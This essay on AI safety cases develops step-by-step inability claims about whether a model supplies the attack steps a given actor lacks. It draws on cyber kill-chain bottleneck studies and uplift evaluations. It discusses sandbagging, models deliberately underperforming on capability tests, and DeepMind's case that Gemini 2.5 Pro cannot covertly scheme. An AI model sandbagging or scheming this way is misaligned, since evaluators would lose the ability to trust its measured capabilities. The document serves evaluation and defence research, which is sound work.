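# Arguing that an AI model cannot supply the steps attackers lack: inability claims by step and actor

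## Safety cases and the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore rigs have long written them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of the method to 1965. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but that work is far from finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability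 brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

The simplest argument a safety case can contain is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. An argument from safeguards instead grants that the model might be capable of the harm and relies on measures such as monitoring to prevent it. Developers have often made inability arguments without writing them down. The British AI Security Institute observes in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making one. But misuse also involves a person, and a model that cannot carry out an attack may still supply the one step that a human attacker cannot manage.

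### How a case fits together

A common notation for safety cases is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid". The most important claims are usually too broad to test, so the writer breaks them into narrower claims until each can be supported by evidence, such as a test result, an expert's judgement or a log. In this notation, an argument is the rule for inferring a broader claim from narrower claims or evidence.

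Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, describe five kinds of argument step, which earlier researchers identified by studying real safety cases. Inability arguments rely mainly on two of them, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, so that "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a list of the ways it might pose such a risk, with a claim about each. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that the author treats as equivalent. For example, an author might claim that a model is bad at finding software flaws because it failed a set of exercises in finding them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes substitution as converting "something measured" into "something useful".

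A decomposition step is valid only if the list is complete and many small, acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, and a substitution step is valid only if the exercises resemble the real activity. Each of these conditions is a side-claim, a supporting claim that the argument step is valid, and it needs its own evidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every reasoning step to be deductive in the end, meaning that the narrower claims and the side-claim together guarantee the broader one. They want this because doubts are easier to miss in a looser argument. An author who cannot yet support a side-claim should still include it and show that it is unsupported.

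A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Some defeaters undercut the evidence without showing that the claim is false, as when the testers ran too few tests or tested an earlier version of the system. Others rebut the claim, as when a second team gets the model to do something the first team found it could not do. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards. By their standard, a case justifies belief only after its authors have looked hard for defeaters and either answered each one or knowingly accepted the remaining doubt.

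### The standard form of an inability argument

The method for arguing inability in this way comes from two papers of 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, supplied the general form, which consists of six claims:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of the attacker, has listed strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
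2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the period of use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at devising strategies, compared with real attackers and with the model.

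A proxy task is a safe, measurable task that stands in for a dangerous one, since it would be irresponsible to test whether a model can build a weapon by having it try. In one of the paper's examples, a model gathers destructive power without human help by earning money and copying itself across the internet until it is rich. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. This task suits an inability argument because it is much easier than the full strategy. A model that cannot open an account is a long way from being able to run a business, although success would prove little.

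Claims 3 and 4 concern elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. To show that a model has an ability, a developer only has to demonstrate it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance produces it too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking of any evidence how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. One measure they cite, for evidence e and claim c, is

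(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

which is near zero when the evidence is about equally likely either way and near one when a false claim would hardly ever produce it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time. If careless prompting makes a capable model fail 80% of the time as well, a failure scores only 0.09 as evidence of inability. If thorough elicitation cuts the capable model's failures to 10%, the same result scores 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula; they value the comparison because it exposes evidence that would have turned up anyway.

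Elicitation has a large effect in practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites work by the testing organisation METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version. On this view, a statement about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits the elicitation.

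Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as the best elicitation method for this purpose. The red team carries out the proxy tasks itself, records how it did them, and trains the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the tasks, at least by the methods in the recordings. It is not proof, because the model might succeed by some other method, the training might go wrong, the examples might be too few or too alike, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind the technique are poorly understood.

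Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety. Testers also give the model easier versions and components of the dangerous task to see how far it falls short of the full ability. The margin must be wide enough to allow for later improvements, especially in scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to let it plan and use tools. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument among the strongest available when the margin is wide. They rate it weak on scalability, since a model able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question.

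*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have already warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in inability arguments should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, and that developers of stronger models will need to argue from safeguards as well.

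### The cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) turned the general form into a worked template for cyberattacks, which developers fill in with their own tests and results. Its main claim is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They deliberately put no number on "unacceptable" because they think tying test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve.

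The template first separates novel attacks, which rely on methods not yet known, from conventional ones. Developers cannot list novel attacks in advance, so the template has them watch for such attacks after release, revise the case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm may occur before monitoring detects it, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. Feakins and colleagues also object that the novel-attack branch ties a claim directly to evidence with no argument in between.

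Conventional attacks are better understood, and the template breaks them down into risk models, each consisting of an actor, a harm vector (the means of attack) and a target. In the main example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of critical national infrastructure. The non-expert is the second of seven tiers of actor, which run from a novice with no technical background to a well-resourced state. Such a person might be a data analyst or an engineer who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same budget and about the same time but one to three years of professional experience, so the two differ almost entirely in skill.

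Developers need not test every combination. The template directs them to the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a model unable to enable these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves considerable effort, but the argument then depends heavily on how the risk models are ranked. A capability that is useless to a novice could still help an expert who has everything else in place.

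The template then substitutes proxy tasks for those in the risk model. To allow automatic marking, it uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to the tiers of actor. To set these thresholds, testers need baselines, which measure what an actor could do without the model under assessment. Here, the baselines are the scores of non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search to help them. Experiments with real people are the best source, although volunteers have neither the motives nor the practical constraints of criminals. The alternative is to use expert estimates. The paper also warns that evaluators may be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly, and that scores on separate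 tasks may not add up to ability in the real world, where skills interact.

The tests are at the bottom of the safety case. Developers can run the model on the exercises automatically, let a human overseer give it hints, or measure how much it helps people in a trial. Goemans and colleagues see a use for automated tests even when the concern is human attackers, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent on top of the model that performs better than the attacker does in conversation with it. The final claim is specific, for instance that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. It comes with a side-claim that the testers elicited the model's abilities to the extent the risk model requires. Modest elicitation may be enough for a case about amateurs, but a case about states needs the best available, and even that may fall short because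 a state may have private training data that the testers lack.

The side-claim can fail because of too little effort or because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The template gives no evidence for its assumption that these are the only two ways it can fail.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The harm differs from a cyberattack, but the argument also treats failure on proxy tasks as evidence that the model lacks an ability. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in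 deployment. They also found no proof that the model had not been sandbagging.

Feakins and colleagues (2026) criticize both founding papers for concentrating on deployment, whereas safety engineers build a case from the first design to the system's retirement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a catalogue of claim, argument and evidence types to the notation, because existing templates, including the cyber one, cover too few of these types. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a checkable account of whether the people who decide on deployment understand the safety case.

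For misuse, the more important change came earlier, between the two 2024 papers. The standard form given by Clymer and colleagues allows for human users, but its central inference is about what the model can execute. It is therefore a whole-task claim that the model cannot complete the harmful task from start to finish. In the Mechanical Turk example, the model's failure to open an account shows that it cannot do the task only if no person is available to open the account. Goemans and colleagues include the person by making the claim about uplift. Uplift generally means the improvement over the baseline that a model gives an actor, but they define it more narrowly as raising an actor's ability to carry out cyberattacks to that of a higher tier.

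However, their unit of measurement is still the tier. The template splits the attack into discovery and exploitation for testing, but it does not separate the parts that the non-expert could already do, or get from someone else, from the parts that would stop them. Its claim is therefore partway between one about the whole task and one about individual steps.

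## Restating the claim: from the whole task to the missing step

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. An attacker, whether a state, a criminal group or a laboratory, usually has some rungs in place already, such as money, staff, materials or expertise, and an AI model may add others. The rungs still missing matter as much as those the model adds, so the same model can be useless to one attacker and decisive for another.

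A safety case can state its claim in terms of missing steps. A missing step is one that an attack requires but a given actor cannot complete with their existing means. A model supplies the step if it raises the actor's chance of completing the step from below a stated threshold to above it, at a cost the actor can bear.

### Three claims

A developer can now make two claims besides the whole-task claim. The strong step claim is that the model supplies no missing step to any plausible actor. The weaker blocking-step claim is that, for every plausible actor and every route to the harm, there is at least one missing step that the model does not supply.

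To state these claims exactly, an author needs a way to write down what an attack requires, such as the attack trees that security engineers have long used. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it underneath. In the main example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. But a thief who plans to overhear the combination must get the owner to say it and be listening when that happens. A goal is possible when every step in at least one way of reaching it is possible.

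*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) defines an attack as a set of basic steps, and calls a successful attack minimal if no smaller set within it would also succeed. Adding steps never makes a successful attack fail, so a list of the minimal attacks describes the whole tree. Each route in a step-by-step safety case is one of these minimal attacks. Minimality matters because an unnecessary step that no actor can do and no model supplies would make the attack look blocked when it is not.

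For a route r, let S(r) be all its steps, and let W be the steps the model can do by itself. For an actor a, let M(a,r) be the missing steps and U(a) the steps the model supplies to that actor. U depends on the actor because a skilled user may turn a half-right answer into a finished step where a beginner cannot. The claims are then:

- Whole-task claim: S(r) ⊈ W for every r. The model cannot do all the steps of any route.
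- Strong step claim: M(a,r) ∩ U(a) = ∅ for every a and r. The missing steps and the supplied steps never overlap.
- Blocking-step claim: M(a,r) ⊈ U(a) for every a and r. The missing steps are never all among the supplied ones.

The formula for the whole-task claim is slightly stricter than the verbal version, because a model might complete every step separately and still fail to combine them.

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro already has the blocking structure, though it concerns a model that acts on its own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind argues that a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument therefore fails if either ability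 is unnecessary. DeepMind's evidence that both are necessary comes from earlier research and its own threat modelling.

### A five-step example

In this hypothetical example, an attack has only one route, with five steps. A novice lacks steps 3, 4 and 5, a trained individual lacks 4 and 5, and a small team lacks only 5. Model A can do only step 5, Model B can do steps 1 to 4, and Model C can do only steps 1 and 2. Every actor can afford to use any of the models and can get it to do every step it is capable of.

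| | Missing without a model | Missing with Model A | Missing with Model B | Missing with Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Trained individual | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| Small team | 5 | none | 5 | 5 |
| Whole-task claim | | true | true | true |
| Strong step claim | | false | false | true |
| Blocking-step claim | | false | true | true |

All three models fail the whole task, but only Model A lets anyone finish the attack. It completes only one of the five steps, which is the one step the small team lacked. The novice is still stuck at step 3 and the trained individual at step 4. A tester who counted completed steps would rank Model A as the safest, because it completes the fewest.

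In the table, Model A satisfies the whole-task claim but violates both step claims, so a model that fails at the whole task may still be able to supply the missing steps. Model B satisfies the blocking-step claim but violates the strong one, so the first claim does not imply the second.

The inferences hold in the other direction, each on one condition. The strong step claim entails the blocking-step claim if the actor lacks at least one step, because a model that supplies none of the actor's missing steps leaves that one unsupplied. The blocking-step claim entails the whole-task claim if some plausible actor who lacks a step can run the model, because a model that could carry out the entire attack would give that actor every missing step.

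If an actor already has every step, M is empty and the strong claim is trivially true, but the blocking-step claim is false because nothing blocks this actor with or without the model. Both step claims should therefore apply only to actors who lack at least one step, and another part of the safety case should cover fully equipped attackers.

That other part may be large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides risk into the number of actors, how often they attack, the chance that their steps succeed, and the harm from each success. The step claims bear directly only on the chance of success. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and identifies the greater risk as attackers working faster and across more targets with fewer resources. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent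 attacks to later work. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) present an illustrative model of cyber harm in which commodity attacks such as phishing, which criminals already carry out, account for about 73% of the harm that AI adds. They say this share results from their modelling choices, so it is not a measurement, but it indicates how much harm a step claim could leave uncounted.

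### Which step claim to defend

One argument for insisting on the strong claim is that Model B satisfies the blocking-step claim, since it leaves every actor one step short, yet it still brings two of them closer to an attack. Before its release, only the small team was one step short. Now the novice and the trained individual are too, and if a helper, a supplier or another tool provides step 5, all three can carry out the attack. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) studies attackers who deliberately combine sources of help in this way, sending successive queries to different models.

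Suppose one developer releases Model B and another releases Model A. The blocking-step claim is true of Model B on its own, yet the two models together enable everyone. If the strong claim were true of each model, combining them would add nothing, unless they could jointly do a step that neither can do alone. The strong claim is also more likely to stay true over time. When attackers gain new means, the blocking-step claim can become false even if the model hasn't changed. But a model that supplied none of the steps attackers lacked before will supply none of the fewer steps they lack now, provided the new means do not let them get more out of the model.

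The claim also depends heavily on which step blocks the attacker. Anterola and colleagues list tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing, as the main barrier at two of the six stages of a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His success is evidence against treating tacit knowledge as a barrier that always holds, though one case in chemistry does not show how many people tried and failed or how well the lesson applies to biology.

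The strong claim may be false of any useful model, because it covers every plausible actor and every step, including routine ones. Some would-be attackers cannot translate a document or write a short program, and a general-purpose model that could not help with such things would have few users. Anthropic met a version of this problem. Anterola and colleagues report that its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which sets out the model's test results, discussed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic conceded that the wording, taken "at face value", described help that "many models already" gave, but it considered this reading too literal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a revision in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Significant help is not quite the same as a supplied step, since it may only save time. Still,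 a standard that many models already breach is of little use for identifying the dangerous ones.

A model may also supply a missing step without changing the harm much. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for the effect of language models on phishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain provider. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the deceptive messages is probably not the bottleneck, although they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. If they are right, a model could disprove the strong claim by writing messages for a criminal who couldn't, while other steps still limited the harm. Anterola and colleagues make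 a similar point about biology, where even very large help with the stages limited by information may barely raise the chance of success while the physical stages remain hard.

Another, more technical objection to the strong claim is that its truth depends on how finely the author divides the attack. If the author merges steps 3, 4 and 5 of the example into one, Model B now satisfies the strong claim, because it cannot get any of the three actors through the merged step. Neither the model nor the actors have changed. Merging the steps does not affect whether the blocking-step claim is true, because an actor completes a merged step only by completing every part of it. If the author treats the whole attack as a single step, the two claims become identical, and both come close to the uplift claim in the cyber template.

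For a capable general-purpose model, usually only the weaker, blocking-step claim has a realistic chance of being true. The strong claim is still useful as a check. A developer defending the weaker claim can list each exception to the strong one to see which steps no longer block which actors.

### The new argument tree

The top claim of the tree is now that, for every route, any plausible actor who lacks one or more steps will still lack at least one of them even with the model's help. Five branches support this claim.

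| Branch | What the author must show | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and steps | The list of routes is complete, and every step on each is necessary | Past attacks, expert threat modelling, outside review |
| Actors | The list of plausible actors is complete | Records of crime and terrorism, threat intelligence |
| What each actor lacks | Each step in M(a,r) is truly out of the actor's reach | Tests of people without the model, failed attempts, market prices |
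| What the model supplies | U(a) contains every step the model supplies | Tests of the model alone, trials with people, elicitation records |
| Combination | The separate results add up to the main claim | Logical checks, tests of linked steps, reviews of other available tools |

CSIS recommends that evaluators report much of the same information, including the harm, what the actor already has, the bottleneck the model eases, and the constraints that remain.

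No test can establish that a list of routes is complete. Schneier advises drawing the tree, giving it to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary, while accepting that everyone may have overlooked an attack. Goemans and colleagues add the defeater that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, in which case developers need help from national authorities to find them. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can complete two of the six biological stages in more than one way, so an analyst who treats each as a single barrier will underestimate the attacker's chance of success. In the set notation, every substitute for a step creates a new route. Three ways of doing one step and two ways of doing another turn one route into six, and the author must find a blocking step on each, though a single step can block all six if they share it and it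 has no substitute.

The author should also settle the list of steps before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer could rescue a failing strong claim by merging steps afterwards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommends that researchers specify the chain of steps a study covers. It also names the possible phases of an attack that its own study omits.

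Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes the parallel proposal for actors. Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and Zhang would have them specify six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, before they evaluate a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The developer then doesn't need to test every actor on the resulting list. If one actor has everything another has, and can get at least as much out of the model, a step that blocks the first also blocks the second. In the example, proof that the small team stays blocked also covers the novice. Testers should therefore concentrate on actors who fall just short of success, whereas the cyber template begins with the "easiest" risk models. This shortcut doesn't work for actors who differ in kind, such as an insider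 with access but no skill and a skilled outsider with no access.

To find out what each actor lacks, the author has to choose a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who have little or no AI. OpenAI's framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry with the tools of 2021. Many analysts instead ask about marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the increase over what is already within reach, and that may include rival models. An old baseline leaves more steps missing, which gives the strong claim more chances to fail but gives the blocking-step claim more steps to rely on. A present-day baseline has the reverse effect. A developer who defends the blocking-step claim should use the present-day baseline, because attackers are not blocked by a step they can already get from another model.

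Evidence about what the model supplies has to cover two situations. An attacker may hand a step over to the model entirely, which developers can study by testing the model alone. Or the attacker may work through the step with the model's help, which requires trials with people, because a model that cannot finish a step by itself may still help a person finish it. For steps that nobody can safely test, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts estimate the effect from indicators such as benchmark scores. A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success, so the author should rely on as few negative results as possible. In the five-step example, the strong claim needs six negative results, one for each missing step of each actor, while the blocking-step claim needs only three, all of which can concern step 5.

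The branch on combination includes further side-claims. One is that the steps do not interact. This may be false, since an actor who gets through step 3 with a model's help may learn enough to manage step 4 unaided. Another is that improvements below the stated level can be ignored, even when a model makes several steps somewhat easier at once. The sets cannot represent such improvements, because in them a model either supplies a step or does not. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their template, where every claim is either true or false. They suggest that developers assign a probability to each claim and propagate these probabilities up through the argument.

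## Finding the steps that hold attackers back

All five branches of the argument depend on a list of the attack's steps. In cybersecurity, an assessor can start from published lists. Lockheed Martin's cyber kill chain divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance (choosing and studying a target), weaponization (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation (making use of a weakness), installation, command and control (keeping a channel to the compromised system) and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. ATT&CK, a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks, is more detailed. It lists attackers' tactics, which are aims such as gaining access, and the techniques for achieving each one.

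*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes how to turn this catalogue into a list for one scenario. The researchers went through the fourteen tactics then in ATT&CK and kept only those where failure would clearly defeat the whole attack. Like minimality in the set notation, this rule excludes steps an attacker could skip. They divided a tactic into techniques where tests measure a model's ability differently for each one, and left it whole where attackers nearly always succeed or where nobody knows how they proceed. They also recorded whether the attacker needs all the techniques, needs only one and can try them all, or needs one and can try only one.

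Some of the researchers' choices suit an estimate of average risk better than a safety case. They sometimes gave the two preparatory tactics a success rate of 100%, because they counted failed preparation as a drop in the number of attempts. A novice who gives up while preparing has reached a step they can't complete, and a safety case should record that step. The researchers also narrowed the scenarios to nine, partly by dropping combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure. That combination is close to the main example in the cyber template. Such attackers generally fail today, but a safety case still has to include them because a model might remove the reason they fail.

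### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Once the list exists, the assessor has to decide which steps hold attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) approached this by considering the time, money and skill that phases of an attack require. They argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a collapse in these requirements for phases that used to demand a lot.

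They began with over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and with incident records from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. From these they selected seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on web applications, and attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The catalogued attempts helped them choose what to study, but did not measure how hard each phase is. These attempts also came from known advanced groups using Google's Gemini models, so they reveal little about what beginners try or where they get stuck.

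Rodriguez and colleagues identified candidate bottlenecks from Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks, then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen attacks since 2010 with exceptionally high impact, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax data breach. Each expert estimated the working days and direct spending needed to repeat each phase of two attacks. Seven attacks had two estimators each, and the other six had one estimator and a second expert who commented on the figures. The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

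| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

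The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks, including those in which a phase was not a bottleneck. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share from 17.6% to 11%. Even weaponization, the most frequent bottleneck, fell below the 10% line in four attacks, and in the major data breaches the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases.

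Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag exercises, each aimed at one or more of the bottleneck skills. The model could issue up to thirty commands per exercise. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

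They also conclude that existing tests neglect evasion and persistence, where the model did comparatively well. They link those skills mainly to two phases of an attack, installation and command and control. But by their own experts' estimates, these phases together take up less than 10% of an average attack's resources. A model that carried out both phases perfectly would save an expert little, though it might still greatly help someone who cannot do them at all.

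The test result is out of date. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 similar exercises, rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that the industry had begun to redesign its measurements. The cost estimates are less dated because they describe attackers who work without AI.

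### Costly steps and impossible steps

The experts estimated costs for a hypothetical median cyber expert at Google. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this single standard to compare attacks by very different groups, and also asked for the minimum a sophisticated adversary would need. They did not ask about anyone less skilled than the median expert, so the survey shows where an expert's effort goes, which may be quite different from what a novice lacks.

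Suppose an attack takes the expert 100 days: 60 on step A, 36 on step B and 4 on step C. Step C isn't a bottleneck under the 10% rule. But the expert may need only four days for it because they have practised it for years or already have the necessary access. A beginner might be able to buy A and B from other criminals and still never complete C. A model that helped only with C would save the expert at most 4% of the work, but it would make the whole attack possible for the beginner.

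Converting everything into money hides this kind of obstacle. Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) had hoped to express an attacker's requirements mainly as a sum of money. Their paper, *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs*, whose method Rodriguez and colleagues partly followed, presents a tool that adds up the cost of an attack and suggests which types of criminal could carry it out. Matching total cost to the attacker's wealth proved "not a very useful way" to identify them, so the tool also rules out types who lack the time, skill or access, or who would not break the law. In the paper's example, an attack on a ship's navigation system, equipment and skill were fairly cheap, and the main difficulty was getting physical access to the ship.

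A phase can also be expensive even if it accounts for a small percentage of an attack's cost. The averages with and without SolarWinds imply that the last phase of that attack alone cost more than $2.5 million. A $250,000 phase of the same attack would therefore be less than 10% of the total, but it would cost more than weaponization did on average, and few amateurs could pay for it.

The rule also depends on how many phases the analyst uses. If seven phases take equal effort, each accounts for about 14% of the total and all seven count as bottlenecks. Haga and colleagues mention versions of the kill chain with up to eighteen stages. Dividing the same effort equally among eighteen stages puts each below 6%, so none counts as a bottleneck, even though the attack is no easier.

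*AEGIS* (2026), a study of automated attack tools for cyber defence exercises, instead defines the bottleneck as the stage at which a tool failed to progress. One tool failed to gain access, while another gained access but stalled afterwards. The researchers then compared each tool's decisions with what a skilled human would typically have done with the same information. This definition is closer to the idea of a missing step, because it concerns a particular actor and an actual failure, but it identifies only the first obstacle. If a tool stops at the second stage, the test provides no evidence about the fifth, so testers should also start some attempts with the earlier steps already complete.

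Cost estimates are still a sensible way to choose which steps to test first. But to support a blocking-step claim, the assessor must judge whether a given actor can finish the step at all, which depends on that actor's skill, money, access and helpers.

### Overlooked routes and badly divided steps

The list of steps needs a side-claim that it includes every route and that every step on it is necessary. If the assessor overlooks a necessary step, the error is on the safe side for the blocking-step claim, which becomes harder to support with one fewer barrier to point to. Overlooking a route is dangerous, because the model may supply everything an attacker lacks on that route. So is including a step that attackers can skip, because the assessor may count it as the barrier. Under the strong step claim, overlooking a necessary step is also dangerous, because the model may supply that step.

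Goemans and colleagues make part of this side-claim true by definition by classing every attack as either conventional or novel. The logic is sound, but the novel category still contains every route that nobody has thought of. In their template, they ask developers to justify the choice of risk models for conventional attacks with work by authoritative third parties or an external check.

Covering every phase of an attack is much easier than covering every route through it. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues "covers every phase of the cyberattack chain". That is true, but the paper lists only 32 representative techniques across the seven phases. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK for corporate networks. The two lists do not match item for item, and any one attack uses only a small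 fraction of the catalogue. Still, an attacker who cannot manage one technique may be able to switch to another in the same phase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also started from the seven attack types but found that they did not capture the full sequence of events, since phishing, for instance, is only one step of an attack.

The evidence also depends on how finely the assessor divides the steps. If a step is too broad, testers may see the model fail at one technique and wrongly conclude that it cannot do the step at all. If the steps are too narrow, the assessor needs more estimates than the data or the experts can provide. The same researchers rejected a detailed attack tree of one typical network partly for this reason. Instead, they accepted the simplification that each tactic either succeeds or fails, even if the attacker uses it several times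 and gets better at it.

Even ATT&CK, the best-documented list, keeps changing. In April 2026, MITRE split one of its tactics into two, and the October release added both techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A safety case should therefore state which version it relies on, and its authors should check their list against each new release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that industry committees could standardise recurring parts of an argument, including the evidence and side-claims each part needs. A developer would then have to show only that the standard suits its case and that the case applies it soundly. Standardising the list of steps this way would give developers less freedom to divide an attack to their own advantage.

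### Planning and joining the steps

Lists of attack phases tend to leave out the work between them. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, argues that the kill chain lacks two critical steps: collecting intelligence and moving fluidly between steps once the attacker is inside. An attacker also has to choose a route, notice when something has failed, change the plan and make the result of one step usable in the next. Someone who can do every listed step separately may still be unable to combine them into an attack, and a model that supplied only the planning could then make the attack possible.

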